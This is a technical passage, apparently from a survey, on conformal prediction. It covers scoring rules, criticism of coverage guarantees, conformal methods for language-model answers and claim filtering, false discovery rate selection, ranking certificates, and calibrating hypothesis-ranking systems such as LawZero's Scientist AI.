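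As in Hoff's proof, accepting a case adds length, and a valid method keeps its sets small by accepting the cases that add the least. Here the score determines how much length a case adds. Where the density is 0.02 per milligram per litre, an answer falls in any given interval of one milligram per litre only one time in fifty, so each answer there represents 50 milligrams per litre of range. If the network in the earlier example had the true densities, accepting its calibration sample with a score of 0.4 would add e^0.4, or about 1.5, milligrams per litre, and accepting the one with a score of 4.1 would add about 60. Unlike Hoff's theorem, this one allows for inputs and needs no prior.

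The true density is unknown in real problems, so the theorem describes what the scorer should approximate. Any increasing function of the best score gives the same sets. A scorer therefore only needs to rank all pairs of input and answer correctly to produce the smallest possible sets, even if its values are badly wrong.

### What set size reveals

Set size therefore does carry information about the scorer. Ryan Tibshirani (2022) points out in the lecture slides *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction* that a better estimate gives a tighter band. The table compares four forecasters on the nitrate problem, with a 90% coverage target and many calibration cases. The true results have a standard deviation of 1 milligram per litre around a mean that depends on the sensors. That mean varies between samples around 25, with a standard deviation of 2. Each forecaster's score is its negative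 log density. The last column gives the average log score in natural logarithms, where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Coverage | Average set length | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True density | 90% | 3.29 | −1.42 |
| Right mean, but states a standard deviation of 0.32 | 90% | 3.29 | −4.77 |
| Ignores the sensors and always predicts the overall distribution | 90% | 7.36 | −2.22 |
| Flat density from 0 to 50, with ties broken at random | 90% | 45 | −3.91 |

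Unlike coverage, set length shows when a forecaster ignores the sensors. It does not expose the overconfident forecaster, whose sets are the best possible. That forecaster has a worse log score than the flat density, which represents no knowledge. In *Marginally Useful*, Cotton (2026) makes the general point using the size of the error as the conformal score. Two forecasters with the same mean then have identical sets at every level, but their average log scores can differ by any amount.

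The length of a prediction set is also hard to interpret without a comparison. The shortest possible average length here is 3.29, but if the results scattered with a standard deviation of 3, it would be 9.87, and a wide interval would not be a sign of a poor network. Since nobody knows the true scatter, the authority can only compare scorers with each other on the same samples.

Even then, which model has the narrower intervals can depend on the coverage level. Suppose one network's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. A second network's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 on 90% of samples and 5 on the other 10%. If the score is the absolute error, the second network has narrower intervals at 80% coverage (±0.77 against ±1.28) but wider ones at 99% (±8.22 against ±2.58).

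Two scorers can also have different set sizes although they come from the same knowledge. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas simulated 500 cases in which the noise grew in proportion to the input, and gave two scores the true mean f(x) and the true standard deviation σ(x). One score was the error divided by σ(x). The other was the logarithm of the optimal score, apart from a constant:

(y − f(x))² / (2σ(x)²) + log σ(x).

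Dividing the error by σ(x) gave intervals that were 12.5% wider on average. The log σ(x) term makes the optimal score stricter where the noise is large, which gives shorter intervals but less even coverage, as in the flood example.

A small difference in average set size can still matter. Heiss and colleagues describe a classifier that passes a case to a person whenever the set contains more than one label. Reducing the average set size from 1.2 to 1.1 could then halve the cost of human work.

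### The information gap

Cotton's main result quantifies how much a forecast loses by relying on one pool of past errors. It concerns split conformal prediction with a residual score, the method most people learn first. The network predicts a single value, and calibration uses only the residuals, the differences between the answers and the predictions. By varying the target coverage level, an analyst can turn the intervals into a full predictive distribution. With many calibration cases, this is the distribution of past residuals centred on the new prediction, so it has the same shape for every input.

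Write R for the residual, X for the input and h for any shape that a forecaster uses for all inputs alike. Cotton compares this forecaster with the best one, who knows the true distribution of the residual for each input, and shows that

loss in average log score = I(R; X) + KL(pooled residuals ‖ h).

The mutual information I(R; X) measures how much the input reveals about the residual, and it is zero if the two are independent. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pooled distribution of residuals to h. The conformal distribution uses the pooled distribution as its shape h, so the divergence is zero and the loss is exactly I(R; X).

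In the flood example, the predicted mean is exact and only the spread of the residuals changes with the weather. A forecaster who knows the weather has an average log score of −1.97. One who uses the same Gaussian for every sample, with the right overall variance, averages −2.22. The conformal distribution has the best shape possible without using the weather, and it averages −2.15. Conformal calibration therefore recovers 0.07 of the 0.26 lost by using a single Gaussian, and the remaining 0.19 is the mutual information.

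Cotton also interprets the gap as a betting profit. If someone sold bets on the laboratory result at fair odds computed from the pooled residuals, a gambler who knew the weather could grow their money by a factor of about e^0.19, or 20%, per sample in the long run. The gap closes only if the spread of the forecast depends on the input, for example when the analyst divides each error by a good estimate of its standard deviation. More calibration data would only make the odds match the pooled residuals more closely, and the predicted mean is already exact here.

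The gap comes from using one residual distribution everywhere. Cotton calls it the price of the split conformal guarantee, which is too strong as a general description, because dividing the residuals by their estimated standard deviation keeps the guarantee and removes the loss if the estimate is right. Cotton's stated scope is narrower and excludes conformalized quantile regression, separate calibration by group and methods that build the conformal step into training. The exact formula for the gap also holds only for the log score. Other scoring rules have a similar gap, but its size is not a mutual information.

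An ordinary conformal interval does not assign probabilities to the values inside it, so it has no log score. If an analyst builds a distribution from intervals based on the size of the error, the extra log loss from ignoring its sign is at most log 2, or about 0.69, and it is zero if the pooled residuals are symmetric. Cotton accepts that conformal prediction is often ideal when the user needs coverage, as in drawing up a shortlist, but criticizes treating the coverage guarantee as a sign of a good forecast. One forecasting library, for instance, includes a table of methods in which only conformal prediction has a check mark for calibration.

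### Recht's criticism and the replies

Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher, put this complaint bluntly on his blog in 2024. Cotton quotes his remark that conformal validity "almost invites you to use garbage prediction functions". Jessica Hullman's blog post *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, from the same year, sets out his other objections. The usual guarantee is an average, while a user wants to know about the case at hand. Researchers concentrate on coverage and neglect width, so one can claim 95% coverage from two data points, which split conformal prediction would achieve by returning every candidate. Decisions based on the sets may themselves change the distribution, which breaks exchangeability. And if people can correct a bad decision later, Recht argues, point predictions followed by further action are nearly good enough.

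Hullman accepts the limitations but not the conclusion. No method expresses all of our uncertainty, and ordinary confidence intervals also depend on assumptions that we usually can't check. The value of a prediction set therefore depends on the decision and on what the person would see without it. Hullman's example is a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions with help from a neural network. The network's probabilities may be too confident because it has fitted them to the training images, and the doctor may have information about the patient that the network lacks. Unlike a list of the network's top five predictions, a conformal set grows when the network is more uncertain. It could remind a hurried doctor of a condition they had overlooked, but it could also distract them with irrelevant ones.

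In *Conformal prediction and people* (2024), Hullman asks for studies of how people use conformal sets compared with the alternatives. A commenter on the earlier post described one, a preregistered randomized trial in which people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee. This supports sets that adapt to the case, but it doesn't compare them with well-calibrated probabilities. Another commenter raised a risk in showing people the sets. Suppose a classifier returns all ten labels for half the cases and a single label for the rest, and the single label is right 80% of the time. Coverage is 90%, but someone who takes "90%" to apply to the single labels will expect them to be wrong 10% of the time, when they are wrong 20% of the time.

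The statistician Andrew Gelman, also in the comments, questions Recht's claim about point predictions. They may suffice for a long series of small decisions, where only the expected value matters, but they fail for a single large one. If a candidate's predicted vote share is 49%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the point prediction is a defeat, but the chance of a majority is 37%. A prediction set also omits that probability, since a campaign given only a 90% interval from 44% to 54% would know that it could win, but not how likely that is.

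In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Gelman and their co-authors call the value of prediction sets for human decisions elusive, because it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to a decision maker's goals. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) starts from the same difficulty and asks how to decide safely when the only reliable information is a set with guaranteed coverage.

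Conformal researchers mostly answer that the method is not a substitute for a good model. Angelopoulos and Bates start from the premise that a model's own scores may be overfit or otherwise untrustworthy, and that fresh data can correct for this. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas write that conformal prediction typically works best when the user already has a good predictor. Hullman adds, in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), that critics often judge the whole field by its simplest variant and ignore methods with coverage for each class or group.

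Recht is right that the guarantee does not discourage the use of a bad scorer. But a researcher who also reports set size has a reason to improve the scorer, or at least its ordering. Set size, like coverage, would not reveal that the forecaster in the table is overconfident.

### What proper scoring rules measure

A scoring rule scores a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best possible average score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The log score is strictly proper. A forecast's average log score is worse than the best possible by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the forecast, which is zero only if they agree.

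The log score shows the problem with the stretched likelihoods. Among spills with a reading of exactly 5, the factory is responsible for 12%. A forecaster who says 88% for the farm has an average log score of −0.37 on these spills. One who trusts the ratio of 485 million scores almost 0 when the farm is responsible and −20 when the factory is, which averages −2.4. That is worse than the −0.69 from always saying 50%, even though the two models have identical conformal sets.

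Comparing log scores doesn't need much data when the overconfidence is this large. In the nitrate table, the true density has a better total log score than the overconfident forecaster in 99% of batches of ten laboratory results. Comparing their conformal sets would not distinguish them even with ten thousand results. Fong and Holmes's check, which compares the model's own interval with the conformal one, would also work here (±0.52 against ±1.64), but only if the vendor reported the network's interval.

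Polson and Zantedeschi prove that a system can combine a poor forecaster with a conformal set that is valid and as short as its family of sets allows, or a good forecaster with a set that is wider than necessary. One of their poor forecasters predicts the next yes-or-no outcome by the share of past successes. If none of the authority's first five samples exceeds a legal limit, it gives the sixth a zero chance of doing so. When the true chance is 10%, five such samples in a row happen 59% of the time, and an exceedance on the sixth then gives an infinite log loss. Adding half a success and half a failure to the counts changes the forecast to 8% and does better whatever the true chance is. In their construction, the set uses a fixed score and ignores the forecaster, so the theorem shows that a guarantee for one doesn't carry over to the other, but not how often their quality differs in practice.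 They also give examples that do well on both counts, such as a Bayesian forecaster with a split conformal set.

An average log score of −1.42 is neither good nor bad by itself, because the best achievable average depends on the noise in the problem and, for a density, on the units. Only differences between forecasters on the same cases are informative. The average also gives no guarantee for the next case, and it requires known answers from the conditions in which people will use the forecast. Cotton recommends improving the density with a proper score first and adding the conformal step last, because that step changes the set but not the density.

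## Sets, selections and rankings of candidate answers

The conformal sets described so far require a scorer that can rate every possible answer. This is feasible for ten labels or a range of concentrations, but not for an open question, where any text is a possible answer. In practice, a language model or other generator proposes a finite list of candidates, and the conformal step works on that list.

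### Answers the model never samples

Suppose an operator asks a language model for the capital of Australia 50 times and groups the replies that mean the same thing. If 30 replies name Canberra, 15 Sydney and 5 Melbourne, a common nonconformity score for each group is the share of replies in larger groups, here 0, 0.6 and 0.9. A split conformal threshold, calibrated on questions with known answers, then determines which groups are in the prediction set.

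If the right answer is not among the 50 replies, no threshold can include it. Suppose this happens for 30% of questions, and these questions get the worst possible score during calibration. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 90% target, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. About 300 questions have the worst score, so the threshold equals that score and the set for a new question contains every group, but its coverage is only 70%. This doesn't contradict the coverage proof, because a true conformal set would contain every conceivable answer at that threshold, while this one contains only the replies that the model gave.

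Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, calls the share of questions whose right answer appears among the replies "matchability". Azizi measured it for three small open models on six question sets, with 50 replies per question and a 90% target. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-8B.

| Questions | Right answer sampled | Coverage | Average answers per set |
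|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (ambiguous instructions) | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA (factual) | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| OpenNQ (factual) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 1.20 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 66.7% | 66.7% | 1.30 |
| PopQA (factual) | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| SimpleQA (factual) | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |

Except on AmbigInst, the sets contained every right answer that the model had sampled, and coverage still fell short of 90%. The lowest coverage was 20.7%, for Gemma-4-E4B on SimpleQA. The sets were also small where they usually missed the right answer, because a model's wrong replies often agree with each other. A user could easily take a set of only one or two answers as a sign of confidence.

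Drawing more samples helps if the model occasionally gives the right answer. If each independent reply has a 1% chance of giving it, 50 replies will all miss it about 60% of the time, and 230 replies about 10% of the time. More samples won't produce an answer the model doesn't know, and Azizi found that neither more samples nor larger models closed the gap on PopQA. Across all six sets of questions, matchability rose only from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters.

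The operator could choose to calibrate only on questions whose right answer the model had sampled. This guarantees 90% coverage on new questions of the same kind, but nobody can tell in advance whether a new question is one of them. Azizi trained a classifier to predict this from the question alone and calibrated on the questions it selected. If the model didn't sample the right answer for a fraction ρ of the selected questions, coverage on them is between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ. In the experiments, coverage averaged 74% on the selected questions and 65% on all questions. The selected questions are easier, so the difference doesn't mean that the sets improved.

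Another option is to add "none of these" to the set when a detector predicts that the right answer is missing. Azizi's detector raised average coverage to 92.4%, if the label is counted as correct whenever the right answer is missing. It added the label for 45.9% of questions, and the right answer was missing in 56.9% of those cases.

### Filtering the claims in a text

A longer reply is usually partly right and partly wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete the doubtful claims from a reply. They connect this to prediction sets by treating a vague statement as the set of more specific statements that imply it. For example, the set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes the correct statement that he was born on a farm near Hodgenville, Kentucky. Deleting a detail enlarges the set, just as raising a threshold does.

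The procedure needs texts in which somebody has marked each claim as true or false:

1. A language model splits each text into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score, such as the number of times it recurs in five fresh replies to the same question.
3. For each calibration text, find the lowest cut-off that removes all its false claims. If a text's claims score 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1, and only the claim with score 2 is false, the cut-off must be just above 2.
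4. Take the split conformal threshold of these numbers as the cut-off for new texts.
5. In a new text, keep only the claims that reach this cut-off, and have a language model join them into prose.

Each calibration text contributes a single number, set by its most confident false claim. If the texts are exchangeable, the probability that a new text keeps one or more false claims is at most α. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) states the guarantee in this form.

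Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 GPT-4 replies from each of three benchmarks. On short biographies, the share of replies with no false claim rose from about 30% to 80%, and the method kept about half of the claims. Raising this share by about 15 points meant removing a quarter of the claims on questions from Google searches and about a tenth on mathematics problems. With only 25 texts for calibration, the share of correct replies had a standard deviation of about 9 points across random splits.

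The guarantee is relative to the labels treated as true during calibration. Mohri and Hashimoto checked every claim themselves with Google, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd-workers. They counted subjective claims as acceptable and unverifiable ones as false. Later work mostly automates the checking. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, used the language model gpt-5-nano to label the claims and compared a sample of its labels with human ones. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) counts a claim as correct if a model's rating of how well a reference text supports it passes a fixed threshold. False claims that the checker accepts add to the real error rate. If 5% of the filtered texts contain such a claim, a guarantee that at most 10% contain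 an error by the checker's standard allows up to 15% in reality.

An empty text contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. If filtering empties 40% of replies and 10% of all replies keep a false claim, the guarantee at 90% holds, but one in six of the non-empty replies contains an error. Chen and colleagues therefore propose reporting how many replies are non-empty, how many of those are free of errors, and whether enough remains to answer the question. They found that filtered replies were often of little use at strict targets, and that the guarantee failed when the questions changed or when they added distracting material. They also found that small models trained to judge whether one text supports another scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

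Deleting claims can also break an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that Mohri and Hashimoto treat a text as factual exactly when each of its claims is. That suits a biography, but a step in a proof means little without the step it depends on. For scientific reasoning, Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, apply a stricter standard that requires each step to be correct and to follow from the steps before it. Their ground truth is physics textbooks and peer-reviewed literature, so the method can't label a claim that the literature has not settled. They report 91.7% scientific validity but only 50.1% correct answers on a physics benchmark. The two can differ partly because their definition accepts valid statements that are irrelevant to the question.

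Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, keep the steps in order and cut the reasoning off at the first suspicious one. They calibrate the cut-off so that the kept part contains a marked error with probability at most α. Higher scores mean a greater risk of error, and in two of their examples the calibrated cut-off was 0.995 for arithmetic and 0.156 for school word problems. A step scoring 0.96 would therefore pass on arithmetic but fail on word problems, so the raw scores can't be read as probabilities of error. With α set to 5%, the method kept 97.2% of the steps on arithmetic, compared with 95.8% for a rule that accepts or rejects whole solutions. On word problems it kept 81.6%, compared with 77.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

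Another way to avoid broken texts is to sample better ones. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the confidence scores of all the claims in a reply and accepts the reply only if the product passes a calibrated threshold. Four claims scoring 0.95 each give 0.81, and ten give 0.60, so a longer reply needs higher-scoring claims to pass. One fixed reply, which declines to answer, always passes. In the paper's tests on biographies and mathematics problems, the method met the same error limits as filtering and produced more useful replies, especially where the claims depended on each other.

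### Accepting candidates from a long list

When a user accepts many candidates, a small error rate for each one can still leave a selection that is mostly false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are true, and a test accepts each false one with probability 5%. About 50 of the 990 false candidates pass. Even if all 10 true ones also pass, about 83% of the accepted candidates are false. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false candidates among those accepted, with the share set to zero when none are accepted.

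Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès published a conformal method for controlling this rate in 2023. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, explain it and extend it. Suppose a laboratory has measured how strongly n compounds bind to a protein, and a model rates new compounds that nobody has measured. The laboratory wants the active ones, whose binding strength exceeds some level. The conformal p-value of a new compound is

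p = (1 + number of measured compounds that are inactive and rated at least as highly) / (n + 1).

If the measured and new compounds are exchangeable, the probability that a new compound is inactive and has a p-value of at most t is no more than t. This is because at most a fraction t of the n + 1 compounds can be inactive and rank that high among the inactive ones.

With m new compounds, accepting every compound with a p-value of at most t therefore lets through at most m × t inactive ones on average. If the laboratory accepts k compounds, the share of inactive ones is roughly at most m × t/k. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule keeps this ratio at or below the target α. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and accepts the first k compounds.

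For example, suppose ten new compounds have the p-values 0.01, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.09, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the target is 10%. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. The fourth p-value is the last one that meets its limit, which is 0.04, so the rule accepts the first four compounds. These include the second, even though its p-value of 0.03 is above its limit of 0.02.

When true candidates are rare, the method needs many measurements. To accept 10 of 1,000 compounds at a 10% target, the laboratory needs p-values of at most 0.1 × 10/1,000, or 0.001. This requires at least 999 measured compounds, with no inactive one rated as highly as the ten. With 100 measured compounds, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, so the rule must accept either at least 100 compounds or none. If 1% of compounds are active, measuring 999 from the same population would itself find about ten active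 ones. The method saves the most work when the unmeasured list is much longer than the measured one, or when true candidates are common.

The false discovery rate is also an average over repeated lists. A method that returns an empty list nine times out of ten, and a list containing only false candidates the tenth time, has a false discovery rate of 10%. So a 10% rate doesn't mean that 90% of the candidates in a particular non-empty list are true, though the share of false candidates in a list is usually close to the rate when there are many candidates and many are accepted.

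### Losses of different sizes

P-values treat every false candidate alike, but one failed compound may cost much more to develop than another. Bai and Jin's method, SCoRE, accounts for this with e-values. An e-value for a hypothesis is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against it. Bai and Jin require an e-value E for which the expected value of L × E is at most 1, where L is the unknown loss from accepting a candidate, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

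For a single candidate, the rule accepts if E is at least 1/α. Then α × E is at least 1, so the loss L is at most α × L × E, whose expected value is at most α. For m candidates, the e-BH rule accepts the k candidates with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which those e-values are all at least m/(αk). This controls the average loss per accepted candidate even if the e-values depend on each other.

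SCoRE builds the e-values from the measured cases. It chooses a cut-off on the model's ratings, and each new candidate that passes the cut-off gets an e-value of roughly

(n + 1) / (total loss of the measured cases that pass + 1).

The 1 in the denominator is the largest loss that the new candidate could cause. Suppose the laboratory has measured 999 compounds and three inactive ones pass the cut-off, each with the maximum loss. The e-value is 1,000/4, or 250. With 1,000 new compounds and a 10% target, e-BH accepts k compounds only if each has an e-value of at least 10,000/k, so at least 40 new compounds must pass the cut-off before it accepts any. If each inactive compound's loss is a fifth of the maximum, the e-value is 625 and 16 are enough.

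Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on four drug data sets, where the loss from an inactive compound measured how hard it is to synthesise. In the data set they show in most detail, which has 906 compounds, they also made the new compounds differ in molecular weight from the measured ones and estimated weights to correct for this difference. Across 100 random splits, the average loss stayed within the target, and the method still selected a useful number of compounds.

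Their language-model test used 600 chest X-rays and a model that writes radiology reports. The loss measured how far a generated report differed from an expert's report on 14 possible findings, which another model, CheXbert, extracted from both. The task was to choose which generated reports to release without seeing the experts' reports. With only 100 calibration cases, the average loss among the released reports again stayed within the target. The ground truth is the findings CheXbert extracts from the expert's report, so the loss doesn't count errors that CheXbert misses.

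In simulations, alternative methods based on general probability inequalities also kept the loss within the target but accepted far fewer candidates. The basic version of SCoRE was too conservative when controlling the average loss per accepted candidate. Dividing every e-value by the same random number between 0 and 1 brought the loss closer to the target and preserved the guarantee, but it made the choice of accepted candidates depend partly on chance.

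### Guarantees on the order itself

A selection divides candidates into accepted and not accepted, but it does not guarantee which accepted candidate is best. Two recent lines of work provide guarantees about the ranking of candidates.

In *Distribution-informed Efficient Conformal Prediction for Full Ranking*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) give each new item a set of possible ranks. Their method needs n reference items whose true order among themselves is known. When these are ranked together with m new items, the set for a new item contains its rank among all n + m items with probability at least 1 − α. The reference items' ranks in this combined list are also unknown, because new items may fall between them. An earlier method by Fermanian and colleagues used worst-case bounds on these ranks, which made the sets very large.

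Liao and colleagues replace the bounds with exact probabilities. If all the items are exchangeable, every way of interleaving the two lists is equally likely. Three reference items and two new ones can be interleaved in ten ways. Zero, one or two new items fall below the middle reference item in three, four and three of these ways respectively, so its merged rank is 2, 3 or 4 with probability 30%, 40% and 30%. The method works out the distribution of the ranking model's error for every reference item in this way, averages these distributions and takes the threshold from the average. This cut the average size of the sets by up to 36%. On ESOL, a chemical data set, the sets had a relative length of 57.6% at a 90% target, compared with 72.5% for the earlier method. They still cover more than half of the possible ranks, so they give little information about where an item belongs.

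*Conformal ordering* (Lee and Ren, 2026) certifies the order of pairs of candidates instead of their ranks. A fixed model orders the candidates by predicted outcome, and the method marks the pairs whose predicted order it can certify, leaving the others undecided. The reference cases must have measured outcomes and be exchangeable with the new candidates, although the calculation uses only which of two outcomes is larger.

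The p-value of a pair is (1 + k)/(1 + n), where n is the number of pairs of reference cases and k is the number of those pairs that the model put in the wrong order with a gap between predictions at least as large as this pair's. To limit the chance of even one wrong certified pair to α, an analyst can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of pairs. The correction soon becomes impractical because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates.

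Lee and Ren's alternative divides the reference cases into groups as large as the list of new candidates. In each group, it finds the largest predicted gap between two cases that the model put in the wrong order. The new list is like one more group, so a split conformal threshold on these gaps works for the whole list at once. The method certifies the order of every pair whose predicted gap exceeds the threshold. The table shows how many reference cases each approach needs before it can certify even one pair, if the chance of any error must be at most 10%.

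| Candidates to order | Pairs | Reference cases, Bonferroni | Reference cases, groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 3,798 | 180 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 98,998 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 9,989,998 | 9,000 |

Lee and Ren prove that any method with this guarantee for all exchangeable data needs many reference cases. With n reference cases and m candidates, the probability that it certifies no candidates is at least m/(n + m) − α. With as many reference cases as candidates and a 10% limit (α = 0.1), it certifies none at least 40% of the time, however good the model is.

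Limiting the false discovery rate among certified pairs requires less data. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule has no guarantee here because the p-values share candidates and reference cases, so Lee and Ren use e-values instead. They tested the method on 32,972 measured interactions between drugs and proteins, with 200 reference cases and lists of 20, 50 or 100 candidates. The false discovery rate stayed at the target for every list length. In their simulations, the method certified more pairs when the model predicted outcomes more accurately.

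The certified pairs also limit each candidate's rank. In a list of 20, a candidate with six others certified above it and four below it ranks between 7 and 16. If the method limits the chance of making any error, then with high probability every such interval contains the candidate's true rank. Controlling the false discovery rate only limits how far true ranks fall outside their intervals on average, and it doesn't specifically protect the top of the list. If 10 of 100 certified pairs are wrong, all ten errors could involve the candidate in first place, whose true rank might then be eleventh.

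## Whether coverage can certify a likelihood model that ranks hypotheses

The selection and ranking methods work when someone can eventually check the candidates, for example by measuring how strongly a compound binds. A scientific hypothesis is often harder to check, and a model that ranks hypotheses is most useful before anyone knows which one is right. To get a coverage guarantee for such a model, an analyst first has to decide what counts as a case. A case could be a whole past problem, a single observation or a simulated world, and each choice gives a different guarantee.

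### A system that weighs written hypotheses

Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, describe a system that ranks hypotheses written in plain English:

1. The language model Llama 3 70B reads a few labelled examples and writes ten hypotheses about the rule behind the labels.
2. The model then applies each hypothesis to the examples and predicts their labels.
3. A formula turns the predictions into a likelihood. Each correct label contributes a factor of 0.95 and each wrong one a factor of 0.05.
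4. Each hypothesis gets a weight based on its likelihood for the latest 40 examples. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the system replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest, and the language model revises the copies.

In one test, each example was a sequence of four integers, labeled 1 if the sum of the digits was even. The weighted hypotheses classified every test case correctly in all three runs. An equal-weight vote among five hypotheses from separate runs of an older method averaged 67.2% accuracy, because the wrong hypotheses outvoted the right one.

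The hypotheses and the formula are readable, but the second step, in which the language model applies each hypothesis, is opaque. A hypothesis with three wrong labels out of 40 is 19³, or about 6,900, times less likely than one with none. If the language model makes arithmetic errors and mislabels three sequences while applying the true rule, the true rule receives the same penalty. The likelihood therefore depends on both the hypothesis and how well the model applies it. Zhang and colleagues name weak arithmetic as a limitation on numerical problems.

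The weights also depend on constants that the researchers chose by hand. With factors of 0.99 and 0.01, three errors would make a hypothesis about 970,000 times less likely. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) starts from those values for a similar likelihood, then fits the error rate to human judgements. It also defines a prior, which for rules about numbers shrinks by a factor of e with every extra word. Zhang and colleagues can't calculate a prior for a text, so they sample hypotheses from the language model and leave the prior out of the weights. They say one version of their method targets a distribution that is close to the posterior but not exactly the same.

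### Calibrating on past problems

The analyst could treat each problem as one case, running the system on past problems with known answers and using 1 minus the probability of the true hypothesis as the nonconformity score. The split conformal threshold then gives a probability cut-off, and the set for a new problem contains every hypothesis at or above it. Zhang and colleagues' seven test problems would be too few for a 90% target, which needs at least nine. They are also hardly exchangeable, since some involve fitting a curve and others guessing a rule about digits.

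*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) uses a larger collection of 1,323 published papers from 12 disciplines. Each comes with a summary of earlier work, a research question and 16 candidate hypotheses, one of which is the paper's own. Each hypothesis is scored by how improbable its text is under a language model given the summary and the question, averaged over the text's length. The score measures how well the hypothesis continues the passage and uses no experimental data.

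Across seven open models, the standard version of this score ranked the paper's own hypothesis first 33% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing and 17% for GPT-5 when asked to rank the candidates. The best of 14 combinations of model and scoring formula ranked it first for 53% of papers and in the top five for 77%. A conformal set based on these ranks would therefore have to include at least six of the 16 candidates to reach 90% coverage. An analyst who picked the best combination would have to calibrate it on papers that weren't used to choose it.

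These papers differ from a new research question in three ways. First, the "right" answer is the hypothesis that researchers published, which may be false. Second, the published hypothesis is always on the list, whereas a generator may miss the truth on a new question, and then no threshold can include it. Third, Rajwal and colleagues warn that the real hypotheses may be better written than the alternatives. If a language model wrote all the candidates for a new question, that advantage would disappear, and the old scores would no longer be exchangeable with the new one. Rajwal and colleagues plan to test the method on unpublished hypotheses next, but they will judge it against expert rankings because nobody knows the answers yet.

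The set can be misleading even when the answers are true and exchangeability holds exactly. Suppose a system has worked on 99 past problems. Ninety were routine, and the system gave the true hypothesis a probability between 0.90 and 0.99. Nine were novel, and in each it gave the true hypothesis 0.02 and a false one 0.95. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, which belongs to the routine problem where the true hypothesis got the lowest probability, say 0.90.

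| | Routine problem | Novel problem |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true hypothesis | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Highest probability of a false one | at most 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Set at a 90% target | the true hypothesis alone | the false hypothesis alone |
| Set at a 95% target | the true one and up to five false ones | the false one, the true one and perhaps one more |

If new problems come in the same proportions, coverage is about 90%, as guaranteed. It is about 99% on routine problems and zero on novel ones. Both kinds of problem usually produce a set with one hypothesis, so the user can't tell which kind they have. A researcher who uses the system mainly for novel problems would get a wrong answer on every one of them, even though the method passes every check of average coverage.

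Raising the target to 95% lowers the cut-off to 0.02, and the sets for novel cases then contain the truth. But the false hypothesis still has the highest probability, and the conformal p-values don't correct this ranking. If the routine probabilities are evenly spread, the false hypothesis has a p-value of 0.60 and the true one has 0.10. An analyst can't turn these p-values into corrected probabilities without a further assumption, as *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* explains for outcomes.

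A separate threshold for novel problems would restore coverage for them, and nine cases are just enough for a 90% target. However, somebody would have to recognise a problem as novel before seeing its answer, and a probability of 0.95 does not show whether it is. The nine past cases would also have to resemble the new one, but a problem may be novel because it resembles no earlier one. Distribution-free conditional coverage is impossible, so there is no general fix.

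Past problems with known answers are also a biased sample, because they are the ones researchers managed to settle. Suppose researchers settle every routine problem but only one novel problem in three. The 99 settled problems then come from 117, of which 27 were novel. The 90% set has about 76% coverage on all problems that arise, settled or not.

The missing answers are a central difficulty for the Scientist AI, which the non-profit LawZero is developing. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* states that nobody observes the truth of hypotheses, so the system treats them as latent variables that it has to infer. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio explains that a model ordinarily has to see examples of a variable before anyone can query it about that variable, and there are no examples of hidden causes. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge,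 which means getting a model to report what it has inferred.) Bengio's strategy is to express the hidden variables in natural language so that people can interpret them. A conformal calibration set would still contain only statements that somebody had verified, such as measurements and proofs. Its guarantee wouldn't extend to statements about, say, a person's intentions, which Bengio and colleagues list among the things nobody can observe directly.

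### Prediction sets under each hypothesis

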